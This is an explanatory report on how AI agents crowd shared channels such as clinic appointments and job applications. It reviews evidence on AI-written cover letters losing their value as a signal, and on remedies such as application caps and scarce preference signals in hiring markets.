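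Learning agents fall into camps that act together. When Johnson let seven agents form groups, they typically split into two opposing camps of three, with one agent left over. A camp of three overwhelms a resource with room for two but fits in one with room for five. Johnson therefore recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two charging stations, and diverse models that learn if there are five stations.

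That advice goes further than the experiment supports. The coin-flippers' odds were set using the capacity and the number of competitors, which real users rarely know. Their success under scarcity is therefore better evidence for well-tuned randomness than for simple AI. Johnson also programmed the group-forming mechanism, and the models had at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

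Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with three or four agents built on commercial models. Larger models overloaded the resource 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, though other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap. Agents choosing at random would overload it about 26% of the time with three agents and one place, or 31% with four agents and two places.

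The clinic has 100 appointments for 400 patients, a ratio of 0.25, so it shouldn't expect better agents alone to clear the crowding. Both games also reward an agent for staying away when the resource is overloaded, but a patient whose agent stays away gets no appointment, so real agents have more reason to keep trying.

### Designing the test

The clinic could start by simulating 400 patients and varying the number of appointments, perhaps from 50 to 300, to cover days with few appointments and days with many. At each level, it should vary the share of patients using agents: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters and all. Testing only the extremes would miss changes like those in the road experiment, where five agents among 20 drivers did no visible harm but 15 did a lot.

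In the test, agents should be free to decide how many requests to send and how often to check for openings. The road and freight experiments fixed the number of requests, so they couldn't measure the extra volume that caused much of the harm in the marketplace. The clinic should test one model alone and then a mixture of models resembling its real traffic, with instructions written in different ways. In the freight study, all 50 shippers used the same prompt template, which is why Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day pile-up as an upper bound.

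The clinic should also test each message it might display, such as the number of free slots, a warning that mornings are busy, or a suggestion to try the afternoon. It should change one sentence at a time and vary how many agents receive it. The format of the information also matters. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), GPT agents synchronized when they read other agents' positions as numerical summaries but not as histograms. Claude agents showed the opposite pattern under one of the settings.

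For each run, the clinic should record:

- total requests, repeat attempts and the number arriving in the busiest minute
- patients served, as a count as well as a percentage
- appointments left empty while other times were oversubscribed
- staff time and computing costs
- waiting times and failed attempts, separately for patients with and without agents.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, show how to test who bears the cost. They simulated car-rental markets with 200 customers, giving assistants to half of them and keeping a tenth permanently without. They ran each market from the same starting point with and without assistants, and with sellers' behaviour either fixed or free to change. Assistants that could act for their users saved them $13.70 per rental day when sellers couldn't respond, but $8.70 when sellers could. Customers without assistants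 paid about 40 cents more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The clinic could do the same by testing first with its staff's procedures fixed, then with staff free to filter requests or close the page early. It should decide in advance what result would stop the launch. It should also repeat each combination many times, since five runs were too few in the freight study to tell whether mixing models had a modest effect or none. Software for such tests exists, including *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment for studying markets of agents.

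### How far simulated results carry over

Simulated people are a weak point in these tests because they can behave differently from real people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared language models playing customers with real customers in 2,790 sales conversations. Among customers who didn't buy, the real ones expressed resistance in 25% of the sampled replies and the simulated ones in 13.5%. Telling the model that it could lose interest barely helped it identify which customers would. A simulated clinic might therefore underestimate how many patients give up. Huang and Xiao's simulated renters read the fine print on 82.5% of days, whereas field tracking of shoppers puts the figure between 0.1% and 1%.

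More careful calibration doesn't necessarily fix this. Before running their full simulation, Huang and Xiao measured how the models behaved and built a simpler market from those measurements. It predicted that customers without assistants would pay $3.60 more a day, nine times the increase in the full simulation. Model behaviour can also shift between tests. In the server experiment, the share of the time that GPT-6 Luna chose server A under the same conditions ranged from 27% to 52% across different dates in October 2026.

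These simulations are useful for finding ways a channel could fail and for comparing designs, but their response rates aren't forecasts. If simulated agents crowd into the same slot, the clinic has a specific problem to check for, though agents using another model might do this after launch even if the simulated ones didn't. Real people are worth including early because in the mixed road groups they adapted in ways that a simulation that assumed fixed human behaviour would have missed.

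A small live trial can then add real stakes. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets, one of which determined the actual exchanges. In two of the other markets, each person randomly received either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. Opus also sold the same items for $2.68 more on average and bought them for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Yet participants rated deals by both models as almost equally fair. A clinic running a pilot should compare the appointments and waiting times patients get, because patients with weaker agents may not notice that they are getting worse results.

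## Hiring: finding out whether applications are too many, too uninformative, or both

Hiring pipelines filled up before anyone could test them, so employers have to use their own records to find out whether they lack the time to read applications, learn too little from the ones they read, or both.

### What the published figures count

The most quoted figure on application volume comes from Ashby, a recruiting-software company. Perry (2026), in *Recruiter Productivity*, reports that Ashby's customers received 291 applications per hire in the first quarter of 2026, compared with "roughly 100" in early 2021. Perry's chart shows 121 for the first quarter of 2021, so the 2026 figure is about 2.4 times as high. The number peaked at 319 in late 2024.

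Applications per hire go up when people apply more, but also when employers hire less. A company that gets 1,000 applications and hires ten people has 100 applications per hire. If it gets 1,000 again the next year but hires only five, it has 200. HR Dive, a trade publication, confused this measure with applications per job when it reported Ashby's figure as the number of applications an open role receives. Ashby's data cover 109 million applications and 247,000 jobs, or about 440 applications per job. That is well above the number per hire in any quarter, presumably because some postings stay up for months and lead to several hires.

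Vendors report very different numbers of applications per opening. Employ's customers received an average of 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 in 2024, according to HR Dive (2026). iCIMS (2025) reported 33 applicants per opening in October 2025, about an eighth as many. The vendors have different customers and may count openings differently, so the gap is of little use for estimating how many applications a typical job receives. Volume is also not rising everywhere. BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* (2026) reports that applications on iCIMS had dropped 10% by April 2026, while openings were 15% above their March 2025 level.

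Workday, whose software large employers use to manage staff, publishes the median number of applicants per filled job. According to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), that median was 69 in October 2026, up from 58 a year earlier. One remote job with 3,000 applicants can raise an average but hardly moves a median. Excluding unfilled jobs also matters. In the first half of 2024, Workday processed 173 million applications for 19 million requisitions (formal requests to fill a job), or only about nine each, perhaps because many requisitions were never publicly advertised (Workday, 2024).

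LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, says job seekers are sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). LinkedIn has also said that applicant volumes have doubled since spring 2022 (AllMind AI, *‘It feels challenging to break through’*). Both claims can be right. If each person sends 30% more applications and the number of openings falls by 35%, each opening gets twice as many. The starting dates also differ, and spring 2022 was near the peak of a hiring boom, when applicants were scarce.

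Growth within one data series is safer to use than a comparison between two. Over a single year, applications per job rose 24% at Employ, and the median number of applications per filled role rose 19% at Workday. Most applicants still submit their applications themselves. The increases add real work for recruiters, but they are far smaller than the hundredfold rise in the hypothetical channel where sending cost two cents.

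### How much of the increase comes from AI

A weak labour market accounts for a large part of the rise in applications per hire. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here* reports that, compared with 2021, recruiting teams are 14% smaller, each recruiter handles 93% more applications, and companies hire 30% fewer people. Total applications have therefore risen by roughly 66% (0.86 × 1.93 = 1.66), and applications per hire by roughly 137% (1.66 / 0.70 = 2.37), which is close to the increase at Ashby. If hiring had stayed at its 2021 level, the same applications would have raised the ratio by only 66%.

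Applications per open role rose by 38% (1.93 / 1.40). This ratio is probably the right measure of how crowded an employer's jobs have become, and it has grown far less than the headlines suggest. The calculation assumes that all Gem's figures cover the same companies, and it counts a role that stays open for months as more work even if nobody new applies.

Other sources also describe slower hiring. BambooHR's *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* (2026) finds that completed hires have fallen every year since 2022 and that employers now fill more jobs from within. In Britain, *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026) links slower recruitment to employment costs, new legislation and economic uncertainty, as well as AI. Young graduates have particular reason to keep applying. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026)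 reports that in September 2026, 42.5% of American graduates aged 22 to 27 were in jobs that don't usually require a degree.

Browser agents cannot have been the main cause of the increase in Ashby's data, because applications per hire peaked in late 2024 and the large AI companies did not sell consumers an agent that operated a browser until 2025. AI could still have contributed to the later part of the rise, since chatbots that draft letters were available from late 2022 and form-filling bots were on sale by 2024. Perry says many recruiting teams see more AI-generated applications submitted by automated tools, but gives no count, and Ashby sells software to detect them.

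Surveys of AI use don't settle the question either. Past the Bots cites Workday's figure that 84% of job seekers used AI in their search. That figure includes anyone who had a chatbot tidy a résumé, even if they sent no more applications than they would have without it.

One-click forms increase the volume of applications just as agents do, by cutting the effort of the next application to almost nothing. A remote job draws applicants from the whole country instead of from commuting distance. Employers add to the problem when they post ghost jobs, which they don't intend to fill, because these collect applications and produce no hires. The Harvard career adviser Gorick Ng told Axios (2026) that candidates now assume every posting is fake and every rejection automated. AI can make this worse from the employer's side. In Wiles and Horton's experiment, it brought in job posts from employers who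 weren't serious about hiring.

An employer can separate some of these causes by comparing its own openings. If applications have risen only for remote jobs, geography is the likely reason. If they have risen for jobs with a one-click form but not for those with a long custom form, the one-click form is the likely reason. A rise across all types of job, together with faster completion of the long form, would be better evidence that AI is the cause.

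The clearest evidence that AI has increased applications comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers around the world bid for them. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. Jobs received an average of 29 applications before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 63 afterwards. The share of jobs that ended in a hire was 97% of its earlier level, so a hiring slump cannot explain the increase.

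More people were applying, and each was applying more often. About 134,000 different workers applied in the later period, up from 92,000, although the period was three months shorter. Workers who had never won a job on the site sent 21% of applications, up from 13%. But there was no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, and layoffs elsewhere might have sent more programmers to the site. Some applicants had also been automating their applications before language models arrived. The site had no plausible record of the worker opening the job post before sending many of the applications, and there were more of these in the earlier period. Galdin and Silbert think they came from software that read the posts directly.

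### Why a letter was worth reading

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an act with no value of its own can help an employer identify strong candidates, provided it is easier for them than for weak ones. Suppose a tailored proposal raises a programmer's expected earnings by $3. A programmer who understands the job at a glance can write one with $2 worth of effort, while a programmer who doesn't needs $4 worth. Only the first will write one, so an employer can find the better programmer by looking for tailored proposals. If AI reduces the effort to five cents' worth for both, both will send one and the employer can no longer use proposals to tell them apart.

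Galdin and Silbert tested whether proposals on Freelancer.com had worked like this. They had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was, and four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A proposal lost all its tailoring points if it differed by less than 4% from another that the same worker had sent. On a small sample checked by hand, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

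The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job post and the submission of a proposal. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged under a minute and a half, for a proposal of 89 words. Proposals that took longer were more tailored to the job, even among proposals by the same worker.

Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their proposals to the job. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance of winning the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. General writing quality had no clear effect.

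| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably looked at | 12 | 17 |
| Average proposal score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a better proposal (one standard deviation) | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a better reputation score (one standard deviation) | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The last three rows of the later column cover only jobs posted after 26 March 2024, almost a year after the site introduced its own tool for writing proposals. Proposals that workers wrote with that tool scored 11.9 on average. Employers looked at more applications per job than before, but at a smaller share of those they received, so this market had become crowded and its applications less informative.

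A better score also stopped predicting good work. Before ChatGPT, each additional point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the person hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, the relationship was close to zero. Time spent on the application still predicted a good result, but employers can't see it. When workers used the site's AI tool, those who spent longest sent slightly less tailored proposals.

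With AI, the proposals' scores became more spread out. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but that difference no longer predicted who would do the job well. A recruiter who checks whether letters sound the same may therefore miss this loss of information.

### What happens when letters carry no information

To estimate the consequences, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. In their model, workers differ in ability and in the lowest price they would accept, and each chooses a bid and how much effort to put into a proposal. Employers see the bid, the proposal and the worker's record on the site. They could learn little about ability from the record, since country, reputation and time of arrival explained only about 3% of the variation. Employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th, so it mattered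 a good deal how well the proposal revealed ability.

The researchers then removed proposals from the model and let workers adjust their bids. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Hiring fell most, by 24%, for the most able workers who also needed the highest pay. They couldn't compete on price and no longer had a way to show why they were worth more.

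These figures describe a simulated market in which proposals are worthless, not actual hiring after ChatGPT. Proposals on the real site still had over half their dollar value in 2024, so the actual shift from this cause was probably smaller.

Total surplus in the simulation, meaning the combined gains of workers and employers, fell by only about 1%. Employers hired less able workers, but the average winning bid dropped from $108 to $103, leaving employers ahead by less than 1%. Workers lost 4%, even though they no longer spent time on proposals. The loss would be larger for able programmers who stopped winning jobs.

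The 1% figure also leaves out congestion. The simulation uses the number of applications from before ChatGPT, so it doesn't count the work of handling twice as many or the lower odds for each applicant. It also applies to small coding jobs, where an employer typically chooses from a list of short proposals and can pay less for a less able worker, which a hospital hiring a nurse on a fixed salary can't do.

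### Does AI always make applications less informative?

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website by comparing members on its more expensive plans, who got its AI writing tool in April 2023, with the rest. They used eight months of data from around that date, covering 5 million cover letters for over 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by how much the keywords in a letter overlapped with those in the job post.

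The tool made letters much more tailored, by 1.36 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of hearing back from an employer by 3.56 percentage points, from about 7%, although that estimate is imprecise and the advantage faded after two months. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back fell by 51%, and the correlation between tailoring and getting a job offer fell by 79%. Workers had used the tool for only 17% of letters, so it seems that a minority of applicants can make tailoring less informative for everyone, because employers don't know which letters AI wrote. However, GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so the tool may not have caused all of the decline.

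Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of hiring, interviewing or job completion. That doesn't contradict the simulation, which predicted a fall in hiring of only 1.5%, small enough to miss. Employers could also have been hiring different people at the same rate.

Both studies found that employers relied more on workers' track records. Cui and colleagues found that past reviews became a slightly better predictor of who heard back. They warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers, even though AI made it easier for newcomers to apply on this site.

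In the wider job market, a personal recommendation is the equivalent of a good review. Using Ashby's data, Perry found that direct applications led to 52% of hires in early 2026, up from 38% in early 2021, while the share from referrals fell to about 17%. The World Economic Forum's *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026) describes referrals as making a comeback, which these data so far don't support.

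On Freelancer.com, the AI tool improved the best writers' letters 27% less than the weakest writers' letters, which narrowed the gap between them. AI could make applications more informative if strong candidates gained more from it than weak ones. Editing restored some of the difference because better writers spent longer revising the AI draft, though most workers sent it almost untouched. When a worker spent one standard deviation more time than usual on editing, their chance of an offer was higher by about half the average offer rate. This is a correlation, and workers may edit more carefully when the job is a good fit.

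Help with writing can also make ability easier to see. In a 2023 experiment by Wiles and colleagues, which Cui and colleagues cite, software that mostly corrected spelling and grammar improved workers' chances of getting a job, and the employers who hired them were no less satisfied. Perhaps good programmers with poor English had been losing work because of their writing. Cui and colleagues also cite a survey experiment by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, in which generative AI made employers and investors less accurate at judging job applications and start-up pitches. The participants knew which applicants had used AI, but real employers usually don't.

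Galdin and Silbert suggest that the result depends on what the applicant wants. A nurse with several offers gains by having AI explain which shifts and wards would suit, and the hospital learns something from the answer. An applicant competing with 300 others gains by having AI write whatever the employer seems to want. Crowding therefore makes applications less informative, because poor odds push applicants to persuade rather than inform.

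### Telling the two problems apart

Ordinary recruiting statistics can conflict on whether applications have become less informative. Perry found that employers interviewed 7–8% of applicants in 2021 but now interview 4.7% for business roles and 3.6% for technical ones, as expected when applications increase. For technical jobs, they now interview 17.6 people per hire, up from 11.6. Less informative applications could explain that, but so could choosier employers. Yet Perry also reports that interviewees are more likely to receive an offer than in 2021, which suggests that recruiters are choosing them better. For a single set of jobs, interviews per hire and offers per interview could both rise only if candidates were turning down many more offers, but Gem reports that acceptance is at its highest since 2021. The averages probably cover different jobs, for instance if one of them leaves out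 searches that ended without a hire.

An employer can get a clearer answer by recording:

- applications per opening, and how many different people sent them
- the share of applications that somebody properly reads
- the share of shortlisted applicants who pass a supervised work test
- the share who pass the same test among applicants picked at random from the whole pile, read or unread.

The random group is the measurement that employers usually lack. Without it, they can't tell whether reading applications is helping.

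An invented company fills ten customer-support jobs a quarter. Two years ago it received 1,000 applications. Its recruiters read 500 of them, picked at random, and shortlisted 50 people, of whom 30 (60%) passed a work test. The company also tested 50 applicants picked at random from all 1,000, and ten (20%) passed. Reading applications therefore tripled the chance of finding someone who could do the job. The table shows these starting figures and four situations the company might be in today.

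| Situation | Applications | Share read | Random applicants who pass | Shortlisted applicants who pass | Improvement from reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 60% | 3 times |
| Too many | 4,000 | 12.5% | 20% | 60% | 3 times |
| Too uninformative | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 times |
| Both | 4,000 | 12.5% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 times |
| Too many, from weaker applicants | 4,000 | 12.5% | 10% | 30% | 3 times |

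If the only problem is too many applications, a shortlist of 50 still includes 30 suitable people. The company spends money handling 3,000 more applications but hires about as well as before. Applicants bear most of the harm because nobody reads 3,500 of the applications, about 700 of which come from people who would have passed. Limiting applications or charging for them is meant to address this problem. If recruiters read the first 500 to arrive instead of a random 500, the harm also falls mainly on applicants without fast software.

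If applications have become too uninformative, the company finds 15 suitable people per shortlist instead of 30. To find ten who can do the job, it has to test about 33 shortlisted people, up from 17. More reading won't fix that, but the company could test people earlier, check facts such as past employment, or ask applicants to give up something, such as time or money, to show that they want this job in particular.

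An employer who tracks only applications and shortlists can't tell the last two rows apart, because in both, 4,000 people apply and 30% of the shortlist pass. But when weaker applicants are the cause, recruiters are still three times as good as chance at picking people, so scrapping the cover letter would remove a useful signal. Stating the requirements clearly, or checking for them automatically, would do more good.

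The work test needs supervision, because an agent that can write the application may be able to take the test too. It also needs enough applicants. If five of 50 random applicants pass, the true pass rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%, which is too wide a range to distinguish between the last two rows. Testing 50 applicants each quarter for a year would narrow the range to between 7% and 15% if the same share passed.

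## Hiring: limiting applications and giving applicants a few signals to spend

Without charging anybody, a job board can reduce the number of applications by closing crowded posts to new applicants. It can also help employers see who really wants a job by giving each applicant a few free preference signals to mark the jobs that especially interest them.

### Closing a post after 50 applications

*Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) tested a soft cap on a large website for remote work such as programming and data entry. A soft cap is a limit that the receiver can lift with one deliberate action. The experiment covered about 46,000 job posts over four months. For a random half, the site hid the post from other job seekers once it had 50 active applications or was five days old, but the employer could click a button to reopen it.

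Capped posts received 11% fewer applications than the others and were just as likely to end in a hire. Horton and Vasserman, presenting an earlier version of the results, also reported no change in pay, hours worked or feedback. Only about 7% of employers clicked the button. Employers with capped posts hired far fewer people who applied after the 55th applicant, and hired earlier applicants instead.

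The cap removed only about two applications per post up to the 90th percentile of posts, ranked by number of applications, and many more from the most crowded posts. Those crowded posts matter a lot to job seekers, because about 10% of jobs drew 40% of all applications. The same worker's application was about 17% more likely to succeed at a capped post than at an uncapped one.

The low number of clicks could mean that employers didn't notice the button. But if they had needed the missing applicants, hiring should have suffered, and it didn't. The experiment is good evidence that employers can do without the last tenth of their applications, but it provides little evidence about stricter limits. Greenhouse's customers receive an average of 254 applications per job, according to Royle, so a cap of 50 would turn away four-fifths of them.

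### The fastest applicants get the places

On the site that Horton and Vasserman studied, applications most commonly arrived about half an hour after the job appeared, but agents can apply much faster. Suppose a job would attract 400 applicants over five days, and 60 of them use agents that check for new jobs every few minutes. If applications are capped at 50, those agents will fill every place before most of the other 340 people have seen the advertisement. Without the cap, a nurse who looks for jobs after a shift could at least have applied.

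Applying early helps even when the number of applications isn't limited. *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search* (Bhole, Fradkin and Horton, 2021) found that employers on Facebook's former job board were more likely to view, answer and interview earlier applicants, though this may be partly because better applicants apply sooner. A limit makes applying early decisive, which gives every applicant a reason to get a faster agent.

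A job board can remove that advantage by keeping the post open for all five days and then drawing 50 applications at random. The employer reads no more applications than under the soft cap, but 350 people write applications that nobody will read. Under the soft cap, most of them would have known not to apply. The board could avoid most of that waste by asking for only a name and a few checkable facts at first, and for the full application after the draw.

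Limiting how many applications each person sends also reduces the number employers receive, without shutting out people who apply late. *Congestion and signaling in the job market* notes that LinkedIn was testing daily limits on Easy Apply, its quick application form, in 2025. A daily limit mainly stops bursts. If it were 20, an agent could still send 600 applications a month, and few people applying by hand would notice the limit. A monthly limit would force people to choose which jobs to apply for, but it could hurt someone who has just lost a job and needs to apply widely.

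### Where the other applicants go

People who find one post closed may apply to another. If they do, an experiment that caps some posts and leaves the rest open will exaggerate how much the cap reduces applications.

Suppose each half of a site's posts would normally receive 10,000 applications. A cap on one half turns away 600, and all 600 go to the other half. The capped posts now have 9,400 applications, 11% fewer than the 10,600 at the uncapped posts. That matches the difference in the experiment, even though the total number of applications hasn't changed. Applications to capped posts would also be about 13% more likely to succeed than those to uncapped posts, but half of that gap would come from worse odds at the uncapped posts.

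Horton and colleagues' experiment assigned the cap post by post, so a simple comparison of the two groups can't distinguish applications that people never sent from those they sent elsewhere. The true reduction across the site could therefore be smaller than 11%. The finding that employers lost nothing is more reliable, because displaced applicants would have given uncapped employers more choice and made the cap look worse for employers than it was.

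Displacement can even be useful, since an applicant who moves from a post with 50 applicants to one with three may fill a job that would have stayed empty. An applicant who moves to a post with 45 brings that post closer to its cap too. A job board can measure the overall effect by capping every post in some occupations or cities and none in others, then counting applications per person across the whole site. The caps need to cover whole occupations or cities because most people who find a post closed will look for something similar nearby. Horton and Vasserman acknowledge that better odds could lead people to apply more, but argue that job seekers would still be better off.

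### Why a signal has to be scarce

Even with a cap on applications, an employer can't tell which applicants would take the job. Applicants can say in a cover letter that they would, but an agent can tell 40 companies that each is the applicant's first choice as easily as it can tell one.

Suppose a person sends 40 applications a month. They would certainly accept an offer from their favourite employer and have a 30% chance of accepting one from any of the other 39. An employer that doesn't know whether it is the favourite should estimate a chance of about 32% that they would accept its offer. If the job board lets them mark one application a month and they mark the favourite, that employer can be sure they would accept, while each of the others lowers its estimate only from 32% to 30%.

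When each applicant can mark five applications, a marked application means a 44% chance of acceptance. When each can mark 40, that chance falls back to 32%, because applicants lose nothing by marking every application.

The number of marks also affects the chance that an unmarked application is read. Suppose everyone sends 40 applications, each job receives 250, and a recruiter can read 50 of them. If each person has one mark and the marks are spread evenly across jobs, about six of the 250 applications carry one. The recruiter can read all six and 44 of the rest, so an unmarked application still has an 18% chance of being read, down from 20% without marks. If each person has eight marks, 50 applications carry one, and a recruiter who reads those first has no time for the rest.

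That threshold is the number of applications each person sends multiplied by the response rate (40 × 20% = 8). In a more crowded channel, where recruiters read only one application in 20, two marks per person would be enough to leave every unmarked application unread.

Applicants won't always send a signal to their favourite employer. If everybody wants to work for the same famous company, a signal may help them more at a less popular one. An employer should therefore take a signal only as evidence that the applicant is more likely than usual to accept an offer.

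### What signals do to a market

Coles, Kushnir and Niederle (2010), in *Preference Signaling in Matching Markets*, start with two employers and two workers. Each employer can make one offer, and everyone's preferences are random. Without signals, each employer makes an offer to its favourite worker. Half the time both choose the same worker, so 1.5 jobs are filled on average.

Now let each worker send one signal to their preferred employer. Half the time the signals go to different employers, and if each employer makes an offer to the worker who signalled to them, both jobs are filled. The other half, both signals go to the same employer and the risk of a clash is the same as before. The average number of jobs filled rises to 1.75.

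Signals help workers but may not help employers. Suppose there are two employers and two workers, and each employer values its favourite worker at 1 and the other at x. Without signals, each employer's expected value is 0.75. If both employers respond to signals, it is (5 + 2x)/8, which is higher only if x is more than one half. An employer also has more reason to respond to signals if its rival does, because an offer to a worker who signalled to the rival will probably be refused.

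In their general model, Coles and colleagues find that letting each worker send one signal increases the number of matches and makes workers better off, but the effect on employers is uncertain. Matches increase most when there are about as many workers as employers. The job board in the example above has about six applicants for each opening, so a signal might add few hires there. Employers in the model already know which applicants they like, so it leaves out the time a signal could save a recruiter with 250 unread applications.

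The market for new economists was an early place to try this. Since 2006, the American Economic Association (AEA) has let candidates send a signal to up to two employers before interviews. In 2026, according to the AEA's *Signaling for Interviews in the Economics Job Market*, candidates chose employers between 10 November and 1 December, and the association sent all the signals on 3 December. Candidates can therefore compare many of the season's jobs before they commit. By contrast, someone who can mark only one job a month on an ordinary job board might do so on the 3rd and see a better job on the 10th.

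Coles and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these signals raise the chance of an interview. In *Preference Signaling and Worker-Firm Matching*, Laschever and Weinstein (2021) report that the effect appears to be larger at liberal arts colleges. That would make sense if those colleges worry more that a strong candidate will turn them down.

Laschever and Weinstein followed signals through to hiring. They studied more than 400 students in an American professional master's programme over five years. Companies invited some students to interview but had to fill their remaining slots by auction, in which every student had the same number of points to bid. Less sought-after companies were nearly twice as likely to hire a highly sought-after student who had won an interview with points as a similar student they had invited. Students who weren't US citizens made up a larger share of hires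 from the auction than from invitations, so some employers had been passing over people they turned out to want. This is stronger evidence than interview rates, but these companies had to meet the auction winners, whereas an employer can ignore a signal on a job board.

### Thirty signals in orthopaedic surgery

The largest body of evidence comes from American medical residencies, the hospital training posts for new doctors. Jing, Seidmann and colleagues report in *Information Technologies and the Search for Top Talent in Competitive Job Markets* that by 2023, seniors at American medical schools sent an average of 78 applications each, and graduates of foreign schools sent 144. Most specialties now give each applicant a fixed number of signals, and some divide them into a few gold ones for favourite programmes and a larger number of silver ones.

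The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) runs the application service. The interview rates below come from AAMC (2026) and are for applicants with an MD degree at the median programme in the 2025–26 season. Some of the signal numbers are from the previous season.

| Specialty | Signals per applicant | Interviewed with a signal | Interviewed without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatrics | 5 | 86% | 59% |
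| Family medicine | 5 | 78% | 49% |
| Internal medicine | 3 gold, 12 silver | 62% gold, 50% silver | 11% |
| Anaesthesiology | 5 gold, 10 silver | 67% gold, 43% silver | 1% |
| Dermatology | 3 gold, 25 silver | 61% gold, 14% silver | 0% |
| Ear, nose and throat surgery | 25 | 37% | 1% |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 30 | 26% | 0% |

In paediatrics, an applicant without a signal still has a better than even chance of an interview. In orthopaedic surgery, that chance is close to zero, so an allowance of 30 signals works much like a limit of 30 applications. AAMC's *Exploring the Relationship Between Program Signaling & Interview Invitations Across Specialties* (2025) warns that a large allowance tempts programmes to use signals as a threshold. The drawback of a small allowance is that most signals go to a few popular programmes.

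These rates overstate what a signal does for an applicant. People tend to signal programmes that suit them and where they have a realistic chance, and AAMC cautions that the figures don't control for everything programmes consider. In three combined or niche specialties, with 10 to 13 programmes each in the data, MD applicants without a signal did slightly better than those with one. Each specialty also chose how many signals to allow, and the most competitive ones may have allowed more because they were already overwhelmed. The table therefore can't prove that giving applicants 30 signals instead of five causes programmes to ignore those who don't signal them.

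Signals also leave other barriers in place. In family medicine, programmes interviewed 12% of international graduates who signalled them, compared with 49% of MD applicants who didn't. An employer that doubts a group of applicants may not change its mind when one of them signals interest.

Applications have fallen modestly overall since signals were introduced. Jing and colleagues report that applications per candidate fell 7.3% in the 2024–25 season, and by 30–40% in some highly competitive specialties. In diagnostic radiology, APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, reports that applications per applicant have fallen 20.2% from their 2023 peak, to 59. AAMC's *Update from Leadership* reports that total applications were down nearly 7% early in the 2026 season, and attributes this to better data on programmes as well as signals. The large falls in competitive specialties would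 make sense if applicants have learned that an application without a signal is wasted there.

Applicants and employers also need to agree on what a missing signal means. A student who has trained at a hospital might assume it already knows they are interested and save the signal for somewhere else. The hospital might then conclude that the student is not interested. AAMC's *Program Signaling for the 2027 MyERAS® Application Season* therefore suggests that applicants signal the programmes they want most, including those where they have already trained. An ordinary employer would need a similar rule for internal candidates and people with a referral.

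### One dream job a month

Greenhouse brought the idea to ordinary hiring in June 2025. Its Dream Job feature lets anyone with a free account mark one application a month across all participating employers. Greenhouse (2025) reports more than 1,200 customers accepting the marks at launch and over 10,000 marked applications. By July 2026 the total was nearly half a million, Royle reports, and the company's chief executive, Daniel Chait, said applicants who used the feature were hired at about five times the rate of everyone else.

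That figure compares self-selected users, so the mark might explain none of it. Suppose an applicant has a 1% chance of getting the one job that suits them and a 0.2% chance at each of the other 39. If they mark the suitable one, marked applications will succeed five times as often even if no employer looks at the mark. Morse (2025) reports an early figure from the company that Dream Job users found work in 20.5 days on average, while others took 35 to 50. This comparison has the same problem, because people who take the trouble to use a new feature may be better organised or more employable to begin with.

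LinkedIn's version, Top Choice, is open only to paying members. LinkedIn says that candidates who use it are 43% more likely to get a message from a recruiter. These users are also self-selected, and a message may not lead to a job.

Greenhouse could hide the mark from employers on a small random share of marked applications and give those applicants their mark back. Comparing hiring rates for applications with hidden and visible marks would show how the mark affects the applicants who use it. To learn whether the feature fills more jobs or only changes who gets them, the company would have to introduce it in some occupations or regions before others.

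The mark is also scarce only within Greenhouse. If five hiring platforms each offered one a month, an applicant could mark five dream jobs in the same month, and each employer would think it was the only one chosen.

### Showing applicants how crowded a post is

Telling people how many others have applied is gentler than a cap on applications. In three experiments in 2019 involving millions of users, Facebook showed some job seekers the number of previous applicants while they were browsing. Bhole and colleagues found that applications to jobs with fewer than five applicants rose by 3.8%, while applications to crowded jobs fell. Total applications rose by less than 1%.

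In *Competition Avoidance vs. Herding in Job Search*, Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026) added a survey experiment and concluded that job seekers prefer less competition. The opposite was also plausible, since a long list of applicants could have suggested that a job was good.

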